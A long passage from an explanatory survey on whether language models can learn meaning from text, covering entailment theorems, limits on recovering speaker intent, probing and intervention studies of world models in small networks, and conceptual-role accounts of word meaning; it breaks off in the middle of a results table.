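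*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves a theorem about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. The paper represents the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so sentence x entails sentence y when the set for x lies inside the set for y. The model has access only to text by many speakers, each of whom has some belief about which world is the real one.

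Their simplest case assumes that speakers pick sentences at random from everything they believe to be true. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then

x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx).

In other words, after saying x, the speaker is just as likely to say y as to repeat x.

Suppose John has 0, 1, 2 or 3 cats, and each number is equally likely. The language has three sentences: N, "John has no cats"; A, "John has at least one cat"; and B, "John has at least two cats". With no cats, a truthful speaker can only say N. With one, she can only say A. With two or three, she says A or B with equal probability each time she speaks. (The calculation leaves out the marker that ends a text, which would change the fractions but not the outcome.)

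| Number of cats | True sentences | B then A | B then B | A then B | A then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | A, B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average | | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Since p(BA) and p(BB) are both 1/8, B entails A. Anyone with at least two cats has at least one. But p(AB) is 1/8 while p(AA) is 3/8, so A doesn't entail B. The whole difference comes from the world with one cat, where A is true and B is false.

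The general proof works the same way. Only worlds where both x and y are true contribute to p(xy), while every world where x is true contributes to p(xx). A world that contributes to both adds the same amount to each. The totals can therefore match only if y is true in every world where x is true, which is what it means for x to entail y.

The proof requires only that people say what they believe and that each text reflects a single set of beliefs. Those beliefs can be false, because someone who wrongly thinks that John has three cats still says B and A together and never N. Like the assertion results, the proof doesn't determine what the words refer to, since the table would be the same if the three sentences were about dogs.

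### Speakers who want to be informative

Nobody picks true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in the 1970s that people in conversation try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill and colleagues modelled this by making the probability of a text z, for a speaker who believes that the world is w, proportional to

exp(α · I(z; w) − c(z))

where I(z; w) is how much the text tells a listener about w, c(z) is the cost of producing it (its length, for instance), and α is a positive number that sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. Under this model, the entailment test becomes

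p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. Each side compares carrying on with stopping. On the right, the speaker has said y and says it again, which costs effort and tells the listener nothing new. If y is exactly as unattractive after x as it is after y, then it adds nothing to x, so x must already entail it.

An erratum later added that the equation can also hold when y nearly contradicts x, an exception described in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024). For example, "She doesn't live in North America" and "She lives in a US state" can both be true only if she lives in Hawaii. The equation compares averages over worlds, so a large gain of information in a few worlds can offset the many in which y is false. For informative speakers, then, passing the test is strong evidence of entailment but not proof.

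The 2022 paper has a more general theorem that doesn't assume Grice's account of speakers. Under this theorem, text probabilities determine a relation between meanings if any two ways of assigning meanings to sentences that disagree about the relation also produce different probabilities. The condition is plausible, since what people say depends on what their sentences mean. But the proof doesn't give a method for working out the relation from the probabilities, and there may be no practical one.

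These positive results don't contradict the 2021 impossibility theorem because they assume a different learner. The theorem's learner had to stop after finitely many questions, while the learner in the later results starts with the exact probability of every possible text. Real models have to estimate those probabilities from finite data.

### How much text it would take

One way to estimate the probability of a pair of sentences is to count how often it occurs. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculated how many sentences this would require. They estimated about 10¹⁰ for four-word sentences, which is roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences, ten million times as many. By their calculation, each additional word multiplies the requirement by about 21, because longer sentences are much rarer. Counting would therefore fail for most of what people write.

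A language model doesn't have to count, since it can assign a probability to a sentence it has never seen. But the test depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the sentence y twice in a row. People rarely do, so a model can estimate p(yy) badly with almost no effect on its training loss. Merrill and colleagues therefore doubted that the test would work on the neural models of the time.

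A small simulation tested whether entailment can be recovered from text. Simulated informative speakers, with three possible worlds and seven utterances, generated up to ten million texts. A simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two separated entailed pairs from others better than chance, and more reliably than raw counts did. This confirms that a model can fill some of the gaps in its data. The simulation isn't evidence about human writers, because its speakers were designed to follow the theory.

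### A signal with the wrong sign

The 2024 paper tried the test on real models and ordinary English. It covered six families of models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, and four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. For each pair, the researchers computed

log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

which is the equation for informative speakers rewritten as a score. According to the theory, the score should be near zero when x entails y and higher when it doesn't.

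The scores separated entailed pairs from the rest well above chance, though far from perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Entailed pairs scored higher, meaning the models found a sentence more likely when the previous one had implied it. With the sign reversed, the test worked on all four collections, and it generally worked better for models that were better at predicting text. When the researchers followed one model, Pythia-12b, through its training, accuracy rose sharply on three of the four collections after roughly a billion tokens.

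For sentences with "and" or "or", however, the original direction worked better. "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but people rarely say the second after the first. Sentences about numbers mostly followed the original direction too.

Merrill and colleagues suspected that the theory was wrong about people. To measure how often writers state what they have already implied, they checked whether the first five sentences entailed the sixth in six-sentence passages from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and an online question-and-answer site. Two automatic classifiers picked out candidates, and the researchers removed the mistakes by hand. The rate ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one of the news collections. They estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most a few times in 100,000.

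About 44% of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier point, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer, for example, complained at length about the oysters' texture and taste and then wrote that the oysters were disappointing. That conclusion adds no information, but it sums up the details for readers.

The researchers considered two explanations for the reversed sign. The first was that people might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. The team worked out a version of the test that would cancel this effect, but the sign stayed reversed, so repetition probably isn't the reason. They think it more likely that giving reasons for a conclusion makes it easier to take in. Once a reader knows what was wrong with the oysters, the verdict takes little effort to process, and a writer who cares about the reader's effort will often state it. In the mathematics,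 the effort y takes now depends on what came before, which adds a term to the score. If that term is large enough, entailed sentences become more likely than others.

This account is plausible but incomplete. It predicts that irrelevant sentences before the conclusion should lower the score. They did for the largest models, but results for smaller ones were mixed. The account also doesn't yet properly explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. The models themselves may also contribute, because networks of this type tend to copy earlier text and may overestimate p(yy).

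Word overlap can't fully explain why the reversed test works, even if entailed sentences share more words with the sentence before them. The test also worked on items such as "Mia was seen" versus "Olivia was seen" after "Olivia saw Mia". Both reuse one name from that sentence, but only "Mia was seen" follows from it. The models' probabilities do seem to carry some information about what follows from what. But the researchers needed labelled examples to find out which direction of the test indicates entailment, so the result is weaker than the theorem, which was supposed to work from probabilities alone.

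### A ceiling on recovering what someone meant

Entailment concerns what sentences conventionally mean. A limit on recovering a speaker's intended meaning comes from a paper of August 2026. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, treat communication as a relation among three things: M, the meaning that the speaker intends; U, the utterance; and C, the context. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers needed to settle something. Their starting point is the identity

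H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is a listener's uncertainty about the meaning given only the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if the listener also had the context, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove.

Suppose half the people who ask "Is there any coconut left?" want some, the other half are checking the stock, and the context always makes clear which. A listener who has only the words faces two equally likely meanings, so H(M | U) is 1 bit. The context supplies that bit, so H(M | U, C) is zero.

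If there are k possible meanings, and p is the probability that a listener or a network recovers the right one, the theorem states that

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(k − 1)

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The proof combines two standard facts of information theory. The first, Fano's inequality, splits the listener's uncertainty into two parts: whether the best guess is right, and which of the other k − 1 meanings is the true one if it's wrong. The second is that processing an utterance can't add information about what its speaker meant. A network's inner states are calculated from the utterance, so the ceiling applies to any network, however large it is and however much text it has learned from.

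If there are ten possible meanings and 1 bit of uncertainty remains, nobody can recover the meaning more than about 86.5% of the time. Since p appears on both sides of the inequality, we get this limit by finding the largest p that satisfies it. At that value, uncertainty about whether the guess is right accounts for 0.57 bits. The guess is wrong 13.5% of the time, and choosing among the nine other meanings then takes up to log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, which adds 0.43 bits on average, for a total of 1 bit.

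The real figure may be much lower. If the 1 bit comes from two equally likely meanings, with the other eight ruled out, the best possible accuracy is 50%.

### Missing pronouns and colour chips

Cheng and Cotterell compared the ceiling with the performance of six models, three trained on text and three that also process images. They fed each model an utterance and trained a small network to recover the speaker's meaning from the model's inner states.

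Their first natural-language test used Mandarin, whose speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener can tell who is meant. The researchers took 904,996 short utterances from television subtitles, each with one pronoun, stated or implied. Speakers had left it out in 20.3% of them. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. A crude rule, which gives the stated pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", scored 85%. None of the models did much better. The paper gives the highest achievable score as 93% in one place and 94% in another.

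That ceiling is only an estimate. It appears to treat each utterance as one of 13 forms (the 12 pronouns or a gap) and to ignore the other words. Those words can help, since a question about whether someone has chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than "I". A reader who made full use of them might score above 94% without violating the theorem.

The second test used a game in which two people see the same three coloured chips and one describes a target chip to the other. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener picked the right chip, and tested whether models could recover the target colour from the description alone. They counted a guess as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the true colour, in a colour space whose dimensions each run from 0 to 1. They estimated a ceiling of 70% on accuracy, and every model scored below it. A description like "darkish red" was enough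 to pick out one of three visible chips, but it fits many shades.

### Who the ceiling applies to

Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on form without context learn "provably impoverished" representations of what speakers intend. How far this applies to language models depends on what "context" covers. In their model, context is everything other than the current utterance, including the earlier conversation, the room and the people in it. A language model normally has the earlier conversation in its input. If the previous line is "What would you like for dessert?", the question about coconut is very probably a request. The relevant uncertainty is therefore what remains given the whole conversation, which may be far smaller than H(M | U). Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to future work.

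Some context is never written down, such as a glance, a gesture, or which chips are on the table. A text-only model can't recover a meaning that depends entirely on such context, and the theorem makes this limit precise. The same limit applies to people. A native speaker of Mandarin who sees one subtitle with its pronoun missing, and nothing of the scene, can't tell which person the speaker had in mind. We would still say that she understands Mandarin, because she knows what the sentence means and which people it could be about.

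The theorem therefore limits what any listener can infer from a single utterance. What a learner can pick up from a very large number of utterances is a separate question. Cheng and Cotterell connect the two by arguing that a system can't learn what it can't represent. Their argument holds for the intention behind one particular remark, but it doesn't rule out learning the range of things people use a sentence to do, or which of them is likely in a given conversation, because other texts often contain the question, the reply and what happened next.

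## What prediction builds inside small networks

The theorems about text concern ideal learners. It is hard to check what a real network has learned from ordinary text, because nobody has a full record of the world the text describes. Researchers therefore train small networks on sequences from a world they know completely, such as a board game or a street plan. The networks still learn to predict the next token, but a simple program can calculate the true state of the world after every token, so researchers can check whether a network has kept track of it.

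These studies give the often loosely used term "world model" a measurable meaning. The *state* of a world is whatever determines what can happen next, such as the position of the pieces or the location of a taxi. In a fairly weak sense, a network has a world model if its inner states carry this information and its predictions depend on it. A stricter test is whether the network treats two histories alike whenever they lead to the same state. Another is whether it uses the state when learning a new task. A network can pass one of these tests and fail another, which explains much of the disagreement between the studies.

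### Reading a network and changing it

The usual first step is to train a probe, as Wu and colleagues did with their artificial logic. Here the probe uses the network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce, to predict the true state of the world after each token. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of these numbers. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it can find information in more complicated forms, but it may also do some of the calculation that the researcher hoped to find in the original network.

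A good score means little without a comparison. Even a network with random weights passes on some information about its input, so researchers often run the same probe on an untrained network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from simple features of the input, and the ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

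U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that gets 80% right sounds impressive, but U is zero if a crude summary of the input also gets 80%.

Even a high U shows only that the network's activations carry the information, not that the information affects its output. Mud on a postman's boots may reveal which street he has just left, but cleaning them wouldn't make him lose his way. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers keep the input the same, change the activations so that the probe reports a different state, and let the network finish its calculation. If it does use the information, its predictions should change to fit the altered state.

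### Othello

The best-known experiment used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

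In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They didn't give it the rules or the layout of the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the games that began with it. That network's error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

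At the best layer, a nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then picked 1,000 positions and changed the network's record of one square in each. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations, not the weights, until the probe's output matched the new board. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on that board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

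They repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned from its training games which moves follow these boards. This is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from something like an internal board.

Linear probes did badly, however, with error rates that never fell below 20%. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, this left open the possibility that the nonlinear probe was itself computing the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed that worry by training linear probes to label squares "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, instead of "black" and "white". These probes got up to 99.6% of squares right.

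The change of labels matters because black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe can add up evidence, but it can't reverse its reading depending on whose turn it is. The earlier probes failed because the researchers had trained them to label pieces as black or white instead of "mine" or "yours".

The simpler code also made intervention simpler. To change a square from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one vector to the activations x at each layer:

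x′ = x + αd

where d is the direction the probe had found for "mine" on that square, and α sets the size of the push. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the more elaborate method. They could also make the network treat an occupied square as empty, with 0.02 errors.

Garg later compared both codes with a baseline that used which player had placed each disc but ignored every flip. For black and white, the baseline got 80% of squares right and the linear probe got 74%, so U is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −0.3. That score is no evidence that the network computes flips. For "mine" and "yours", the linear probe got 99% against a baseline of 81%, which recovers more than 90% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

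The board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions at this stage, which suggests that the network combines a shortcut with the longer calculation.

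Other networks give similar results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features. *MetaOthello* (2026) cautions that similar representations don't prove that networks use them in the same way, so it repeats the interventions.

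Researchers agree less about what to call the result. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello work as evidence that large language models build world models. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that the interventions support only a narrower claim, that the network acquired a representation of the board that plays a role in predicting moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and credits the network with a systematic understanding of the game. The experiments establish the narrower claim, but the claim of understanding also needs a theory of what understanding is.

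### Programs that move a robot

Bender and Koller imagined a learner that got Java code with no inputs or outputs. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) gave a language model both, but withheld everything that happens in between. They used part of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a small grid. The five commands they used move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker.

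Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of grids, written out as tokens, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turned the first grid of every pair into the second. The robot's intermediate positions never appeared. After training on next-token prediction, the network could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

Jin and Rinard used probes to read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle while the model wrote programs. They combined the three accuracies into one score. As this score rose during the second half of training, it closely tracked the share of programs that were correct.

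The activations might contain only a list of the commands so far, which the probe had learned to carry out. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the same programs and activations but changed what the commands meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, all five commands got new meanings. For example, "turn right" moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the changed meanings. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones, because the new meanings were no harder to carry out than the originals.

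| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Nonlinear, one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Nonlinear, two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes did worse in every case, so the activations seem to contain some information about where the robot really is. But with all five meanings changed, the most powerful probe lost only about six points, which suggests it could work out much of the answer itself. The score of 82.3% is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the gap between the columns is better evidence. Jin and Rinard changed the commands' meanings, not the network's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the network uses the robot's position when it writes a program.

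The result still counts against Bender and Koller's condition that a developer must equip a learner to interpret tests of code. This network learned to interpret the grids without a developer equipping it to, because doing so helped it predict the program.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can give good predictions and still behave as if its picture of the world were badly wrong. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed this with taxi routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions, such as "N" or "SW". They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

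All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and linear probes could read the taxi's location more than 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues gave the first network new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

They then applied two stricter tests. In the compression test, two routes bring the taxi to the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so the network should accept the same ones after each. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different states, and the network should recognise continuations that are legal from only one of them. The researchers also introduced detours, replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

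| Training routes | Compression score | Share of distinctions found | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Even the network trained on random routes failed the compression test half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew a map from its routes, the map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's own mistakes, was much more accurate. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street plan.

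For the network trained on random routes, that conclusion now looks wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map in its activations from which they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this map, they chose moments when the taxi was one move from its goal and changed the position encoded in the activations to another intersection, from which a different move would reach the same goal. In 200 such cases, the network chose the move that suited the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it only 8% of the time when they substituted the codes of random intersections.

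The network also represents which streets connect which places. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code for an intersection and then fed in a legal move, the code for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets. They also found a separate "compass" that represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but struggled to reach distant goals.

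They traced the failures to the way the network stores its map. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so their codes overlap. On unusual rides, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens and the code for another intersection can become stronger. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. The map-drawing test made this more likely because its routes typically had endpoints 32 moves apart, while training rides typically started 9 moves from the goal. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test routes for a similar reason, so that failures of long-range planning wouldn't be mistaken for errors in the map.

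When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1. The researchers also had to supply the true position themselves. The experiment shows that the network's map is good, but errors in tracking its position on that map still lead to wrong turns.

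The older criticism holds up much better for the networks trained on shortest routes. In the one trained on exact shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. (The linear probe of 2024 had located the taxi 91% of the time in a network of the same design, so the amount of information found also depends on how one looks for it.)

### Orbits without gravity

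A network could also model its world well enough for one task but be unable to apply what it learned to another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined this by training a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

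The simulated planets followed Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force, giving it 1% of the true values for our own solar system. It did poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The search found a different formula for each sample of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. The same method recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the masses, positions and velocities.

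Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on a few examples. A network that relied on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. For the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, pretraining on Othello barely changed how often this happened (0.70 with pretraining and 0.71 without). Pretraining also made the transformer worse at telling different positions apart.

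The networks tended to group together boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to output the board itself, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This doesn't refute the findings from the earlier Othello interventions, because a network can use the board to predict moves without drawing on it when fine-tuned for a different task.

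*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, suggests that the orbit network failed partly because predicting orbits doesn't require Newton's law. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had described the planets' paths as ellipses, and anyone who knows the ellipse can continue the path without calculating a force. The researchers trained networks on a simpler version of the problem, with one planet and a fixed sun, and used continuous coordinates. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so its network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and learned this only roughly.

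Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, which are enough to work out the planet's velocity, the probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The network with the longer history also made more accurate predictions, so lower error went with Kepler's ellipse rather than Newton's forces.

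This evidence comes from probes, so it is weaker than the evidence from the Othello and taxi interventions. The networks also predict coordinates, not tokens. But it shows that a network can lack a Newtonian model and still have some other model of orbits. Ellipses are a real feature of orbits, though they would be little help in predicting what happens when another star passes close by.

### When low error requires a model

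*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) argues that a system that is very good at predicting the next token must have some sort of understanding. One of its examples is a geometry proof in which the next token names a point. Someone who knows geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain which point it is. A network that reliably predicts such tokens in new proofs must have some way to work out what they depend on.

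Vafa and colleagues prove an exact version of this for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. If a model allows every legal next token after each legal sequence, and no others, then it also allows exactly the right set of complete sequences, so it cannot have a wrong map.

A program can predict legal moves in a game almost perfectly without tracking the state of the board. Their example is a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move unless that column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, more than 99% of its moves are legal.

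Training loss has the same weakness because it is an average. Suppose a network does not encode some difference between two states, and its loss is one bit higher whenever that difference affects the next token. If that happens once in 10,000 tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.0001 bits. Gradient descent then gets only a weak signal to correct the omission, even if the difference matters greatly to someone taking a detour.

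A network is therefore most likely to model the state when many different histories lead to it and its details often change what comes next. Random Othello games and random taxi routes meet both conditions. Expert games and shortest routes follow narrower patterns, and the networks trained on them did much worse on the compression and distinction tests. The random datasets were also far larger, so variety may not fully explain the difference. But quantity alone was not enough. The network trained on routes with traffic had about 14 times as many training tokens as the one trained on exact shortest routes, and it still scored only 0.05 on the compression test.

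If two accounts of the world make the same predictions, even a perfect score can't show which one a network has learned. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces predict the same orbit for a single planet circling a star, so the network learns whichever is easier for it to find. Training data that included cases where the predictions differ, such as two stars passing close to each other, would penalise the wrong account.

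People write about ice in recipes, accident reports and physics lessons, and a network that tracks what heat does to ice can predict all of them better. Ordinary text probably also contains subjects that appear only in a few stock phrases, and for these, remembering the phrases may lower the loss just as well as tracking how the subject behaves.

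## Meaning as a pattern of relations between words

A network could learn a great deal about how ice, heat and water are related without any contact with ice. How much it would miss depends on how much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. According to conceptual-role theories in philosophy, most of it does.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use this view to answer Bender and Koller. They object that the octopus argument assumes that reference determines meaning, and they give examples of phrases that have meaning but no referent, or that have different meanings but the same referent. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there is no such instrument. They can also reason that the "king of San Francisco" would presumably live somewhere grand, although there is no such person. "Morning star" and "evening star"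 both refer to Venus, but people used the two terms for a long time without knowing that.

Ordinary objects raise the same problem. A country could issue postage stamps made of clear glass, or stamps too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who understands "postage stamp" has considered all these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that people can't have learned the term as a range of referents. The stamp has the same role in every case: someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because "stamp" was already tied to "payment".

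Their example from physics is f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people who use the equation can say very little about what force or mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about force and mass still have meaning.

On this view, a model that assigns a high probability to people sticking stamps on letters has learned part of the meaning of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill would look for such roles in how the model's inner states relate to one another. Text can supply the necessary clues because human concepts produced it, much as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity because gravity produced them.

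The examples are good evidence that reference isn't the whole of meaning, but weaker evidence that a system could have meaning with no reference at all. People who understand "aphid-sized accordion" have usually seen an accordion, and physicists can measure acceleration. In each example, the term without a clear referent is connected to others that have one, whereas a text-only model may have no terms with referents to start from.

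Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that language models fully capture human concepts. They treat reference as "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's role, one that matters for some concepts but not others. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", including what a coconut looks like, and that it could not pick one out. They compare it to a person who doesn't know that water is H₂O. They also expect that senses and the ability to act would give models a richer understanding. They therefore disagree with Bender and Koller partly about whether to call what the octopus does have "meaning".

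*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects this defence. It argues that words need the right kind of intentions behind them to be meaningful, that language models can't plausibly have these intentions, and that conceptual roles can't replace them. Piantadosi and Hill reply that a model's inner states cause its words, and that if those states have conceptual roles, the words express an intended meaning. That reply will persuade only people who already accept that conceptual roles are enough for meaning.

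### How prediction arranges words

A language model stores each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers that we can picture as an arrow. To predict the next token, the network turns the text so far into another vector, h. It then compares h with the vector u of every token in its vocabulary, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This sum, written h · u, is large when the two arrows are long and point the same way. The probability of token w is

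q(w) = exp(h · u_w) / Σ exp(h · u_v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the text so far is "a squeeze of" and the next word is "lemon". Gradient descent changes the vector for "lemon" by

η (1 − q(lemon)) h

where η is a small step size. The vector moves towards h, and it moves further if the model had given "lemon" a low probability. The vector of every other token moves away from h, in proportion to the probability that the model gave it. On another page the next word after "a squeeze of" is "lime", and its vector moves towards much the same h. Words that occur in the same contexts therefore end up with similar vectors.

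The formula also tells us where this process leads. If we divide the probability of one word by that of another, the sums cancel:

log (q(lemon) / q(lime)) = h · (u_lemon − u_lime)

If the two words were equally likely in every context, the right-hand side would be zero for every h. As long as the contexts are varied enough, this requires the two vectors to be identical. In real text, some contexts favour "lemon" and others favour "lime", and the difference between the vectors records which ones.

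These differences can line up. Suppose that in every context, "aunt" is more likely than "uncle" by the same factor that "queen" is more likely than "king". Then the formula requires that

u_aunt − u_uncle = u_queen − u_king

The four vectors form a parallelogram, and one direction represents the difference between female and male. In practice the factors are never exactly equal, so the pattern is only approximate. The network also adjusts each vector based on the surrounding words, so it can treat "lime" differently in a sentence about mortar.

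The same process can reproduce relations among things in the world. Local news, train timetables and weather warnings mention Leeds and Bradford together far more often than Leeds and Lisbon. If nearby towns tend to share contexts, they will tend to have similar vectors. Anyone with a table of the distances between towns can redraw the map, although it may come out rotated or as a mirror image. Two sets of things have the same *structure* in this sense if we can pair off their members so that the relations within one set match those within the other.

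### Colour words and compass points

Colour is a good test because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) took the 18 colour terms that Americans used most often when naming 330 coloured chips. They placed each term in a colour space where distance corresponds to perceived difference. They took vectors for the same terms from BERT and two similar models, all trained on text, and checked whether terms close together in the colour space also had similar vectors.

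Abdou and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 if both spaces order the pairs of colours by similarity in the same way, and about 0 if the two orderings are unrelated. BERT's best layer reached 0.26. For any two pairs of colours, such as red and orange versus red and blue, this layer matches human vision on which pair is more alike roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained.

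This agreement is real but modest, and it may not require a large network. FastText, an older and simpler method that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, and the best of three simple counts of neighbouring words scored 0.17. The agreement was also coarse. In both spaces, violet was close to purple and lavender and far from olive and grey, but the order of colours within such clusters didn't match consistently.

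Julian Michael imagined an octopus that learned how colour words are related and then came ashore to see a few examples. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-3 and four sizes of GPT-2. They described small worlds in text, such as a grid of zeros with a single 1 in the top right corner, labelled "northeast". They wrote colours as amounts of red, green and blue, so (255, 0, 0) was "red". The prompt gave labelled examples from one part of a domain, such as north and east, and the model had to label examples from another part, such as south and west.

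GPT-3 may well have seen tables of colour codes in training. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds, so that "red" went with another colour's code but the colours kept their relations to one another. In a third version, they scrambled the labels, which destroyed those relations. The table shows the share of new concepts that GPT-3 named correctly on its first attempt.

| Domain | True world | Rotated | Scrambled | Guessing among the domain's words |
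|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions (left, top and so on) | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
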